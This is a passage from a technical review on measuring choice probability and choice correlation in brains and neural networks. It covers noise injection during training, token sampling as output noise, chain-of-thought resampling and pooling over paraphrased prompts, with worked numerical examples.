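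Several experiments have found at least part of the pattern. Chicharro and colleagues note that more sensitive neurons had higher CPs in the MT recordings. Krug, Curnow and Parker (2016), in *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions*, had monkeys judge which way a cylinder made of moving dots was turning. They aligned the dots' motion with the recorded neuron's preference on only half the trials, which changed its firing rate substantially. The neurons still remained highly sensitive to the depth cue that distinguished the two rotations, and CP correlated with sensitivity.

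But the pattern does not always hold. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* compared a texture task with an orientation task in the same two monkeys and found that choice-related activity in two early visual areas was unrelated to the neurons' sensitivity.

Even a perfect match does not show that the animal reads a particular neuron. Suppose two units have f′ = (1, 0.5), noise variances of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.5. The second unit's response is then half the first's plus extra noise, so the best readout gives it a weight of zero. Its CC is still 0.5, the value predicted from its sensitivity. The match is therefore evidence about the readout as a whole, and the same limit applies to a network trained with noise.

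### Training on noisy inputs

Noise on the input affects training in a similar way. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considered a network trained to minimise half the squared difference between its output and a target. If every input value has independent noise of small variance η², then for the purpose of finding the best network,

error with noise ≈ error without noise + ½η² × average of |g|²

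where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. (With several outputs, the penalty adds up their squared gradients.) The noise therefore penalises steep functions, whose outputs change a lot when the input changes a little.

Expanding the error in powers of the noise also produces a term that multiplies second derivatives by the difference between the output and the average target. At the minimum, that difference is itself of order η², so the term is negligible. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) puts the penalty from injected Gaussian noise in the same family.

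Under small input noise, a unit's CC is the cosine of the angle between the unit's gradient and the gradient of d. Training noise flattens d most in directions that contribute little to accuracy, so the gradient of d turns towards more useful directions. Training noise can also change the units' gradients. A unit with the same index may therefore have a different CC in a noise-trained network than in an ordinary one, even if the images and noise samples are identical.

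Bishop's result does not cover strong noise, so experiments are a better guide there. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) compared 20 people with eight standard image classifiers on 800 images from 16 categories. They blended each image with one of two kinds of noise. Pixelated noise was independent at every pixel, while phase-scrambled noise had the coarse, cloudy structure of natural images without their edges. The image's weight in the blend, called the signal share, ranged from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image.

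People needed a signal share of 0.255 to reach 50% accuracy in pixelated noise and 0.315 in phase-scrambled noise. The networks needed more signal in both cases, 0.535 and 0.446, and had more trouble with pixelated noise, which people found easier. When pixelated noise made up at least half of the blend, the networks also strongly favoured a few answers, such as "hare", "cat" and "couch". This would be a problem for a same-trial design, because an image that sits at the decision threshold without noise may lie far to one side of it once noise is added.

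Jang and colleagues then continued training one of the networks, VGG-19, on noisy images. Training at a single noise level improved accuracy on noisy images but reduced it on clean ones. Mixing clean images with both kinds of noise at many levels avoided this trade-off. The resulting network had lower thresholds than all 20 people and, like them, did better in pixelated noise than in the other kind.

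Jang and colleagues also compared human and network thresholds image by image, because better accuracy alone would not make the network a better model of people. Another 20 people watched each object emerge gradually from pixelated noise and stopped the display when they recognised it. Their thresholds correlated at 0.53 with those of the noise-trained network and at 0.24 with those of a control network that had the same amount of extra training on clean images. Thresholds from two halves of the human group correlated at 0.94, so the noise-trained network still did not account for much of what makes an image hard for people.

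The two networks diverged after the first few layers. Pixelated noise increasingly disrupted activity from layer to layer in the control network, while later layers of the noise-trained network suppressed it. The networks also differed in how well they matched brain scans of eight people viewing clean and noisy objects. From the fourth layer up, the pattern of similarities among responses to different images was closer to that of the visual cortex in the noise-trained network than in the control network.

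Jang and colleagues used external noise and did not correlate single-unit activity with choices. Their results do show that one network can tolerate image noise that causes systematic errors in another with the same architecture.

### Switching the noise off after training

If training noise changes what a network learns, some of its effects should remain after the noise is removed. Dapello, Marques and colleagues tested this in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* with VOneNets, image classifiers whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex. This stage has fixed weights and adds independent Gaussian noise to each unit. The noise variance equals the unit's activation, which resembles the variability in cortex. The noise is on during both training and normal use, so the later layers can adapt to it.

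Adversarial attacks are tiny changes to an image designed to make a network misclassify it. A standard ResNet50 correctly classified 75.6% of clean images and 16.4% of attacked ones, while the VOneNet version correctly classified 71.7% and 51.1%. A VOneNet trained and tested without its noise was 30.6 percentage points less accurate than the full VOneNet on attacked images and 2.6 points more accurate on clean ones.

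The network kept more than half of its gain in robustness when it was trained with noise but attacked and tested without it. The noise had therefore changed what the later layers learned. A same-trial design on a VOneNet could leave this noise on to avoid testing the later layers with unfamiliar fluctuations.

Some networks perform worse when the noise used in training is removed. In *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026) studied recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at every time step. They added noise to the units either inside the activation function, f(input + noise), or outside it, f(input) + noise. The tasks included calculating a sine, navigating a maze and tracking a position from speed and heading.

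Networks trained with noise outside the function did best on the function-calculation tasks with no noise at test. Networks trained with sufficiently strong noise inside the function did best with some noise at test, often at about the training level. Less noise at test made their outputs more consistent but biased.

The bias comes from the bend in the activation function. Suppose the function sets negative values to zero, and a unit's input is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Only the positive fluctuations pass through, so the unit's average activity is about 0.40σ, whereas without noise it would be zero. Training adjusts the other weights to compensate for this extra activity. If the noise is then removed, the extra activity disappears but the adjustment remains and causes an error.

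Eckstein and Srinivasan calculated how far the noise shifted the networks' resting states in the function-calculation tasks and used these shifts to predict the output errors that occurred without noise. The predictions closely followed the actual errors across inputs. Eckstein and Srinivasan also explain that training favours this fragile arrangement because operating near the bend reduces the variance that reaches the output when noise is inside the function, but does not protect against noise added afterwards.

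A run without noise is therefore not always a neutral baseline in a same-trial design. Turning the noise off can move d relative to its threshold, and so can adding noise inside the activation functions of a network trained without it.

Researchers often turn training noise off before they analyse a network. For example, *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes recurrent networks trained to judge either motion or colour, with noise of 0.05 on the units during training and none during evaluation. That noise was outside the activation function, so removing it was probably fairly safe. The motion and colour signals were also noisy, which could still make units and choices vary together, but that variation would come from outside the network.

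### How far test-only noise moves the activations

Noise that is small in each unit can still create patterns of activity that a network never produced in training. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units, but its activity on ordinary inputs varies along only 100 directions. Independent, equal noise on every unit has about 98% of its variance in the other 3,996 directions. Training with this noise would penalise later layers for responding to those directions. If the noise is added only at test, training has left those responses largely unconstrained, so the network's choices under noise may reflect behaviour that never occurs in normal use.

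An experimenter could instead draw noise with the same covariance as the layer's ordinary activity. This keeps the activations closer to their usual patterns but makes the units fluctuate together, so a unit can have a high choice probability (CP) even if the readout doesn't use it.

The strength of the noise also matters, because strong noise can change a unit's average activity as well as making it fluctuate. If a unit has an average input of 1 and the activation function described above, noise inside the function with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves its average activity at 1.00. A standard deviation of 1 raises it to 1.08, and a standard deviation of 3 raises it to 1.76.

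A sweep, which repeats the experiment at many noise levels, can show where such changes begin.

1. Record the activations, accuracy and decision variable without noise, and at the training noise level if there was one.
2. Increase the noise from a very low level in regular multiples, keeping its relative size across units the same.
3. At each level, record the average activation of each unit, the average of d, the accuracy, the share of each choice and the CCs.
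4. Look for a range in which the averages stay close to their reference values and the CCs hardly change.

The last step works because multiplying all the noise by the same factor does not change CC in the linear model, provided there is no separate output noise. If the CCs change as the noise grows, the linear approximation is failing. At low noise levels, d may never cross its threshold, so CP is undefined, but CC is still measurable.

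Accuracy alone is a less reliable guide, since unchanged or better accuracy doesn't prove that the network's calculation is unchanged. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) reports that adding random values to trained weights reduced accuracy to near chance once the noise was well above the weights' standard deviation, but that noise at some intermediate levels improved performance.

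The noise level also has to be specified together with its location, because the same standard deviation can disturb a network much more in one place than in another. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) found that networks were consistently more accurate with noise added before the activation function than after it, because the function filters out some of the noise.

*Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning* (Kolesnikov and Semenova, 2025) describes copies of a digit classifier with 20 hidden units, each trained with a different amount of noise after the activation function and tested across a range of noise levels. With independent noise added to each unit, the copy trained without noise was the least resistant to noise. A copy trained with a noise standard deviation of 0.45 matched its accuracy of nearly 90% when the test noise was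 off, and did better as the noise increased. The copy trained with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the units' whole range of activity, reached only about 35% accuracy in training and about 60% when the test noise was reduced.

Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, varied the training noise in speech and image networks and also found a limit to its benefits. Robustness to attacks peaked at an intermediate noise level, and the image network's accuracy on clean images fell as the noise increased. In this kind of experiment, a separate network is trained at each noise level, so a change in a unit's CC between levels could come from different weights as well as different noise.

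Kolesnikov and Semenova also tested noise that added the same random value to all 20 hidden units. Copies trained with this noise became almost completely resistant to it, even when it was stronger than in training, probably because they learned readout weights that cancel a shared fluctuation. This cancellation happens when the weights in the difference between any two logits add up to zero. If the copies did learn such weights, their units would fluctuate without changing d, so CC would be undefined, or zero if d also had output noise. In a copy whose weights did not cancel, the shared value would be the only source of variation in both the units and d, so the units' CCs would be all 1 or all −1, even for units with a readout weight of zero.

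## Sampling the answer token

Most language models vary their answers from trial to trial without added noise or any change to the network or prompt. A chatbot may answer "yes" to a question on one run and "no" on the next, because the program running the model draws each token at random from a set of probabilities. The program makes each draw after every unit has taken its value, so the units can vary between trials only if the model has already written some sampled text.

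### From activations to a drawn token

One forward pass of a language model gives scores for one new token. Hydari and Iqbal detail the calculation, which has five steps.

1. The layers turn the text so far into a list of activations at each token position. The program uses the list at the last position, which can incorporate information from all the earlier ones.
2. The output weights turn these activations into one logit for every token in the vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries.
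3. The program divides every logit by the temperature, T.
4. The softmax function raises the number e to the power of each result and divides by the total, so that the values are positive and add up to 1.
5. The program gives each token a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, generates a random number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains it.

With z for the logits, the probability of token i is

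P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …]

The customer-service model can look up the order, escalate, ask a question (logit 1.0) or refuse (logit −1.0). With the logits unchanged, its probability of looking up the order is 0.869 at temperature 0.5, 0.637 at temperature 1 and 0.453 at temperature 2.

Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If only the top two actions in this example were kept, looking up the order would have a probability of 0.76 and escalating would have 0.24. The other two actions could never occur, so an experimenter who needs trials of a rare answer would need to turn these filters off.

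If only two answers matter, the other logits drop out. Let d be the logit of answer A minus the logit of answer B. Among the runs that end in one of the two, the share that end in A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

### The draw as noise added to the logits

There is another way to make the same draw that shows where the randomness enters. The program adds an independent random number, gᵢ, to each scaled logit and picks the token with the largest total:

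token = the i with the largest zᵢ/T + gᵢ

Adding noise gᵢ to each token's logit and choosing the token with the largest sum reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly if each gᵢ is drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use this method to separate text generation into a fixed calculation and a set of random inputs. Given the noise values, the prompt and the weights determine the whole text. Their formula has no temperature, but it can be included by dividing the logits by T before adding the noise.

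For two answers, the program picks A if d/T + g_A − g_B is above zero. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, which is symmetrical and has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81. Its probability of exceeding −d/T is 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), the same as the softmax result. Multiplying everything by T gives

choose A if d + η > 0, where η = T(g_A − g_B)

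Sampling is therefore a form of output noise, with a standard deviation of 1.81T on the scale of the logits.

The program generates the Gumbel values without using anything in the network, and the activations computed before the draw are fixed for a given prompt, so the noise is independent of them. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that other sampling procedures can give the same probabilities. One example is the single random number in step 5, which is also independent of the activations.

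### Why temperature leaves choice probability at 0.5

If the inputs to the three-unit network are 1.2 and 2.4, its activations are 1.2, 2.4 and 1.2, and its weighted sum is 1.2 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 2.4. With a threshold of 2, this gives a logit gap of 0.4 in favour of choice A.

| Temperature | Gap after division | SD of sampling noise | Share of choice A | Activations | CP of every unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
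| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.2, 2.4, 1.2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.81 | 0.60 | 1.2, 2.4, 1.2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.63 | 0.55 | 1.2, 2.4, 1.2 | 0.50 |

Changing the temperature changes how often the network makes each choice, but each unit's activation is the same on every run, so choice probability (CP) stays at 0.5.

Sampling the answer weakens the correlation between units and choices when the units are also noisy. With independent noise of variance 1 on each unit and the average of d at its threshold, the three units had CPs of 0.94, 0.70 and 0.50 if the network always made the higher-scoring choice. If it samples at temperature 1 instead, the first two fall to about 0.73 and 0.61. An experimenter who adds noise to the units can avoid this weakening by taking the highest-scoring answer on each pass or by correlating the units directly with the logit gap.

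These results apply to repeated runs of one prompt. If an experimenter pools runs from different prompts, unit activations and answers can vary together because both depend on the prompt.

### Why decision noise in a brain has a different effect

*A computational analysis of the relationship between neuronal and behavioral responses* (Shadlen, Britten and colleagues, 1996) also included noise after the pooling stage in its MT simulations, but the model neurons still had choice probabilities above 0.5.

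In the equations of *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration*, decision noise reduces every neuron's covariance with the choice by the same factor, which never reaches zero.

In the earlier example with 100 weakly correlated neurons in each pool, every neuron had a CP of 0.61. Adding decision noise with the same variance as the pooled signal would reduce this to 0.57, and noise with ten times that variance would reduce it to 0.53. Even then, the neurons would still fluctuate, and an experimenter could detect their relation to the choice with enough trials. In a fixed network, every entry in Σ is zero, so no number of trials will reveal a relation.

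### How much sampling changes the answers

Sampling also leaves many models with too few trials of the less common answer. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same four-choice general-knowledge questions ten times at each of three temperatures. They prompted the models to give the letter of the answer first, and most runs stopped after three tokens, so the models could write almost nothing before answering.

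A model counted as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. For Llama-3-8B, the share of consistent questions fell from 53% at temperature 0.3 to 25% at 0.7 and 11% at 1.0. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, it fell only from 98% to 94%. The smaller model's accuracy also dropped, from 59% to 43%, while the larger model's stayed at about 80%.

Large logit gaps produce stable answers like these. With a gap of 3, the less likely answer appears on about 5% of runs at temperature 1 and 27% at temperature 3. Raising the temperature gives more runs with the less likely answer, but it also makes irrelevant tokens more likely, and the units' activations still don't vary between runs.

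Sampling does not reproduce the amount of variation among people either. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 published experiments on human reasoning into a common format and gave them to 50 language models. In a comparison at temperature 1, responses to the same item varied 72% as much across repeated runs of GPT-5.2 as they did across people. The figure was 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus.

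The human figure measures differences between participants, many of which may be lasting differences of opinion. A model that reached 100% would vary from run to run as much as people differ from one another, which could be far more than one person varies when answering the same question again. To match the model to a single observer, an experimenter would need repeated answers from the same people.

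Wu and colleagues also asked models to estimate the distribution of human answers instead of answering as one participant. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, these estimates were much closer to the human data than ten sampled answers. On text experiments, the median difference from the human data was 0.11 for the estimates and 0.29 for the samples, where 0 is a perfect match. A model's sampling variability is therefore a poor guide to how much variation it can predict in people.

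The standard prompts in these experiments asked for an answer followed by a brief explanation. If a model answered first and wrote no hidden reasoning, its activations at the start of the answer would be the same on every run, no matter how much its answers varied.

### When sampled text comes before the answer

Many models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Each sampled token is added to the network's input for the next step, so the activations at the decision token, where the model gives its answer, can differ between runs of the same prompt.

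Suppose a model judges whether a statement is plausible, and begins its response with "Usually" on half of the runs and "Rarely" on the other half. The logit for "yes" is 1 higher than the logit for "no" after "Usually", and 1 lower after "Rarely". At temperature 1, the model answers "yes" on 73% of the runs that began with "Usually" and 27% of those that began with "Rarely".

A unit has an activation of 2 after "Usually" and 1 after "Rarely". If an experimenter compares a random "yes" run with a random "no" run, the unit is more active in the "yes" run 53% of the time and equally active 39% of the time. Counting ties as half, its choice probability (CP) is 0.73. Every other unit that is more active after "Usually" has the same CP, including any that have no effect on the answer. Units that are less active after "Usually" have a CP of 0.27.

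Among the runs that begin with "Usually", all activations are again the same, and CP returns to 0.5. This holds for text of any length because, with fixed weights and exact arithmetic, the prompt and the tokens written so far determine every activation. Any covariation between a unit and a later choice must therefore come from differences in the text. The text acts like a stimulus that changes from run to run, except that the model generated part of it.

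A high CP in this setting has three possible explanations. The sampled word may change the unit's activity, which in turn changes the answer. The word may change the unit's activity but affect the answer by another route. Or the text may have determined the answer before the experimenter recorded the unit, so that the unit's activity reflects that earlier decision.

In *Choice signals in sensory cortex*, Macke and Nienborg draw similar distinctions for neurons. A neuron's activity may correlate with a choice because it affects the choice, because the choice affects it, or because a common input affects both. The earlier conclusion that a choice can't affect the units that produced it applies to a single forward pass. But over many passes, a model can in effect settle on an answer early in its text, and that early answer can influence the units at every later position.

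### Decision feedback to sensory neurons

Neuroscientists have found evidence that an animal's developing decision affects its sensory neurons. In *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*, Nienborg and Cumming (2009) recorded 76 neurons in V2, an early visual area, while two monkeys judged whether a patch of dots was nearer or farther than its surroundings. The patch's depth changed randomly on every video frame for two seconds. The experimenters compared the average depths before "near" and "far" choices to measure how strongly each moment of the stimulus influenced the decision.

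This influence fell over the course of the trial, which means the monkeys relied mainly on what they saw early on. If CP came only from the neurons' effect on the choice, it should have fallen too. Instead, among the 57 neurons with CPs above 0.5, the average CP levelled off after about half a second and stayed there.

Reward size provided a second test. When a large reward was available, the monkeys used more information from the stimulus and performed better. A purely causal account predicts higher CPs on these trials, but they were lower. Nienborg and Cumming suggest that the monkeys began each trial with a bias that also altered the response of sensory neurons. This bias would have affected the choice more when the monkeys paid less attention to the stimulus.

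They also found that the neurons responded about 16% more strongly to the same depths on trials that ended in their preferred choice. This change in gain resembles the effect of attention and was larger in neurons with higher CPs. Nienborg and Cumming conclude that signals from later brain areas contribute to CP, but acknowledge that a sufficiently complex pattern of shared noise might also explain the results.

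Wimmer et al. (2015), in *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*, model both the influence of sensory neurons on the decision and the feedback from the decision to those neurons. During the trial, the sensory contribution falls while the feedback rises, and together they keep choice probability (CP) steady.

Feedback can also reach neurons that respond to a stimulus the animal is ignoring. *Decision-related feedback in visual cortex lacks spatial selectivity* compared choice correlations for a stimulus the animals had to judge with those for one they had to ignore, and found broadly similar distributions. The correlations differed in V2 in one of the two animals, but the difference emerged late in the trial, and the animals had relied mostly on the early part of the stimulus.

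The comparison of time courses would also work in a language model. At each position in a chain of thought, an experimenter can measure both a unit's CP and how much the answer still depends on what the model writes next. A CP that stays high after the answer has become almost certain would suggest that the unit reflects a decision already made. The unit could still matter, because the network may need its activity to pass the answer to the decision token.

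### Resampling from a fixed point

To find out when the text determines the answer, researchers stop a model partway through its response, keep what it has written, and have it generate the rest many times. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) used this approach on GPT-3.5 and found evidence that single tokens can change the outcome. Answers that looked certain at the end had often been much less certain earlier in the response.

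*Forking Fast* (2026) estimates the distribution of final answers from each position along a path generated by always taking the most probable token. The distribution stays constant or drifts slowly over long stretches, then changes sharply at a few forking points, sometimes after a single token. A same-trial design would find most covariation after these points, because tokens elsewhere change the text but have little effect on the answer.

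Small samples can create false forks. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, an estimate from 20 continuations has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a 20-point jump between neighbouring positions could easily be chance. With 100 continuations, the standard error falls to 5 points.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) tests the effect of whole sentences by generating 100 continuations that keep a given sentence and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes something else in its place. It then calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers, which is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If the model answers "yes" 70% of the time with the sentence and 50% without it, the divergence is 0.09.

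This comparison can underestimate a sentence's influence if the model writes the same thing again in other words. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore compares the original only with replacements that differ in meaning. It also counts how many times an experimenter must remove an idea before it stops reappearing, and proposes a second measure based on continuations in which the idea never reappears.

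These methods can show which words made the answer vary. If a unit has a high CP across all runs of a prompt, and its CP falls to 0.5 when an experimenter fixes one early word, then that word was responsible for the covariation between the unit's activity and the answer. This doesn't show whether the unit passes the word's effect on to the answer or only responds to the word, because fixing the word removes the unit's variation in both cases.

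Storing the random noise lets experimenters compare individual runs more closely. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) generates alternative versions of student writing by recording the Gumbel noise behind a text, changing the model's input, and replaying the same noise. In a same-trial design, an experimenter could replace one early word and reuse the noise for every later token. Under the same numerical conditions, any difference between the two texts would then result from the replaced word.

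But the pairing depends on the sampling method. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that two methods can give identical probabilities but different answers for what a particular text would have been after a change. The average effect of the replaced word over many runs does not depend on the method, so it is safer to report than the result for a single pair.

### Answers that are predictable before the reasoning starts

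Sometimes the prompt largely determines the answer before the model writes anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small and medium-sized models on four kinds of yes-or-no questions. They averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and took the difference between the two averages as a feature direction. They then used this direction to predict the model's answers to new questions.

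The area under the ROC curve was at least 0.988 for every model on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, between 0.81 and 0.96 on sports questions, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, where Gemma 2 9B got 65% right without reasoning and 90% with it. The models apparently worked out more of the answer while writing on these questions.

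These areas use the same formula as CP but compare activations across different questions, so they measure how activations and answers change together with the prompt. If one question were run repeatedly, the activation along this direction at the end of the prompt would be constant. The direction may therefore have a CP of exactly 0.5 even though it can change the answer. Cox and colleagues found that adding it to the activations during reasoning often reversed the answer, and did so more often than adding random directions of equal size.

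They also tested whether the models' answers depended on their reasoning. For each combination of model and task, they took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, no more than 20% of the answers changed. But when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake pointing to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, the task in which reasoning had helped least. Later text can therefore change an answer even when that answer is predictable from the prompt.

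If the prompt nearly determines the answer to a question, the question is poorly suited to a same-trial design because few runs will end in the other answer. Logic questions are more promising, but a unit's CP on them will depend on what the model happened to write in each run.

### Variation at temperature zero

The softmax formula is undefined at a temperature of zero because it would divide by zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that most programs therefore skip the random draw at this setting and break any ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary. This removes the sampling noise, but rounding errors can still change the result.

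Batching is one cause, and Hydari and Iqbal list several others, including numerical precision and the way some large models route tokens to different parts of the network. Fixing the random seed does not remove this variation, because it does not come from the random number generator. Users of a commercial service usually can't control the variation.

In the Thinking Machines test, the first split came after 102 tokens and affected only 0.8% of runs, so a one-word answer at the start of that response would not have varied. But in a long chain of thought, a single early split can change the rest of the text and produce large differences in later activations.

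Rounding can reverse a choice only when the two leading logits are almost equal, and how close they must be depends on the number format. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Two logits in that range stored in bfloat16 can tie or swap order after a small rounding difference, but a gap of 3 is much less likely to be reversed.

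Unlike sampling noise, rounding errors occur inside the forward pass, so they make the units' activations vary slightly. Choice probability (CP) can be misleading here because it depends only on the rank order of the activations, not on the size of the differences. If a unit's activation is always a millionth higher on runs that end in choice A, its CP is 1. An experimenter who expects a unit to be constant should report its standard deviation alongside its CP, or round the activations before comparing them.

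At ordinary temperatures, sampling noise hides this effect. Suppose rounding makes a logit gap vary with a standard deviation of 0.001, and a unit tracks this variation perfectly. If two equally likely answers are sampled at temperature 1, the unit's CP would be about 0.5003, and an experimenter would need roughly 40 million runs to place it three standard errors above 0.5.

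## Rewording the prompt

Rewording the prompt can change both a model's answer and the activations of its units. If the model answers with its first token, sampling can change the answer but not the activations. An experimenter can write 20 paraphrases of one question, run the model once on each, and treat the 20 runs as repeated trials. This method doesn't require choosing a noise level, and each paraphrase is text that a user might write, unlike token embeddings with added noise.

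In one experiment, *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on five wordings of a counting task whose correct answer was 10. For each wording, the paper reports the model's answer and the number decoded from its activations just before layer 26.

| Wording | Number decoded before layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
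| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |
| "List first" | 8 | 8 |
| "Simple" | 8 | 8 |

Across the five wordings, the decoded number and the answer have a correlation of 0.75. The stimulus is different in every row, so this correlation does not show that the activations and the answer fluctuate together, as it would between repeats of one stimulus.

### What pooling over prompts measures

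Let r be a unit's activation, and let c be 1 if the model answers "yes" and 0 if it answers "no". The law of total covariance splits their covariance over all runs of all prompts into two parts:

cov(r, c) = average of cov(r, c | prompt) + cov(r̄, c̄)

Here r̄ is the unit's average activation for a prompt, and c̄ is the share of "yes" answers to that prompt. The within-prompt part, cov(r, c | prompt), measures whether the unit and the answer vary together when the prompt stays the same, which is what a same-trial design is meant to test. The between-prompt part, cov(r̄, c̄), measures whether prompts that make the unit more active also make "yes" more likely, which is a shared dependence on the stimulus (tuning).

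Before the model writes any text, the prompt fixes every activation, so within-prompt variability is zero for every unit and all the remaining variability is tuning to the wording. If the model writes a chain of thought first, the sampled text can make within-prompt variability non-zero, and experimenters should report it separately from the variability due to wording.

Suppose a unit's activation is 1 under prompt A and 0 under prompt B, and the model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. Within each prompt, the unit's activation is constant, so its choice probability (CP) is 0.5. If the experimenter pools equal numbers of runs from the two prompts and compares a random "yes" run with a random "no" run, there are four kinds of pair, depending on which prompt each run came from.

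| Prompt of the "yes" run | Prompt of the "no" run | Share of pairs | Unit more active in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.64 | "yes" run |
| B | A | 0.04 | "no" run |
| A | A | 0.16 | neither |
| B | B | 0.16 | neither |

If ties count as half, CP is 0.64 + ½ × 0.32 = 0.80. Every pair that isn't a tie compares two different prompts. If the model always gave its more likely answer, it would answer "yes" to A and "no" to B, and CP would be 1.

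Wording can have this effect even if it explains less than half of the variation in the answers. In this example, the variance of c is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from sampling within a prompt and 0.09 from the difference between prompts. Wording therefore accounts for 36% of the variance in the answers but all of their covariance with the unit.

The result also depends on which paraphrases the experimenter writes. If a third prompt produces an activation of 1 in the unit but a "yes" probability of only 0.2, the pooled CP drops from 0.80 to 0.64, although the network is the same.

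Running each prompt more often doesn't solve this problem. Ten paraphrases run 1,000 times each produce 10,000 answers but only ten values of each unit. Across ten prompts, the correlation between an unrelated unit and the share of "yes" answers has a standard deviation of 0.33 by chance, however many times the model answers each prompt. If activations are roughly normal across prompts, about 41 of 4,096 unrelated units would have correlations beyond ±0.76. A test that shuffles individual runs would treat the 10,000 answers as independent and make many of these chance correlations look highly significant, so the experimenter should shuffle whole prompts.

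### Perfect correlations in the three-unit network

Suppose each paraphrase shifts both inputs to the three-unit network, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, by the same amount, t. The activations become 1 + t, 2 + t and 1 + t, and

d = (1 + t) + 0.5 × (2 + t) = 2 + 1.5t

All three units rise and fall exactly in step with d, so each has a choice correlation (CC) of 1, even the third, whose readout weight is zero.

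If a paraphrase instead raises x₁ by t and lowers x₂ by t, then d = 2 + 0.5t. The second unit has a CC of −1, although its readout weight is positive. A researcher who took the sign of CC as the direction of the unit's influence would wrongly conclude that the unit lowers d.

Real paraphrases change a model's input in many ways at once, so CCs will usually be less extreme. But a small set of paraphrases still isn't enough to determine the readout weights. Twenty wordings can make a layer's activations vary along at most 19 directions. If the layer has 4,096 units, the covariance matrix Σ of their activations has no inverse, and many different sets of readout weights would fit the data equally well.

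### Pooling over stimuli in neuroscience

Neuroscientists also pool trials with different stimuli when they have too few trials of each. To keep the neuron's stimulus tuning from affecting the result, they usually standardise its responses to each stimulus first, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. They then combine the trials and compute a single value called a grand CP.

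*Potential confounds in estimating trial-to-trial correlations between neuronal response and behavior* (Kang and Maunsell, 2012) showed that this procedure can make CP too low when the choices are more uneven for some stimuli than for others. Suppose a neuron's response is on average 1 unit higher before choice A than before choice B for each of two stimuli, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Its CP is 0.76 for each stimulus. The monkey chooses A on 90% of trials with one stimulus and on 10% with the other.

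When 90% of trials end in A, the overall average is close to the average for A trials. Subtracting it leaves A trials at +0.1 and B trials at −0.9, on average. With the other stimulus, A trials average +0.9 and B trials −0.1. Most A trials in the pool are therefore centred on +0.1 and most B trials on −0.1, so the grand CP is only 0.60.

According to Chicharro and colleagues, Kang and Maunsell proposed correcting the mean and standard deviation for the unequal numbers of A and B trials. In this example, subtracting the midpoint between the two choice averages puts A trials at +0.5 and B trials at −0.5 for both stimuli, which restores the CP of 0.76. The correction assumes that CP is the same for every stimulus. Chicharro and colleagues warn that if it isn't, a neuron's grand CP can differ between two tasks just because the tasks used different mixtures of stimuli.

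Separating the effects of stimulus and choice can change the interpretation of a recording. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, studied monkeys judging their own motion. Tuning in MSTd mainly reflected sensory input, while choice-related signals dominated in the ventral intraparietal area, even though neurons in the two areas seemed to have similar tuning during the task.

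This separation is impossible in a fixed network, where each unit has only one activation per prompt. The standard deviation within a prompt is zero, so standardising would divide zero by zero. If the experimenter only subtracts each prompt's average, every activation becomes zero and CP is 0.5. Standardising over the whole pool avoids the division by zero but keeps the activations in the same order, so the CP in the two-prompt example would still be 0.80.

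### A brain test applied to language models

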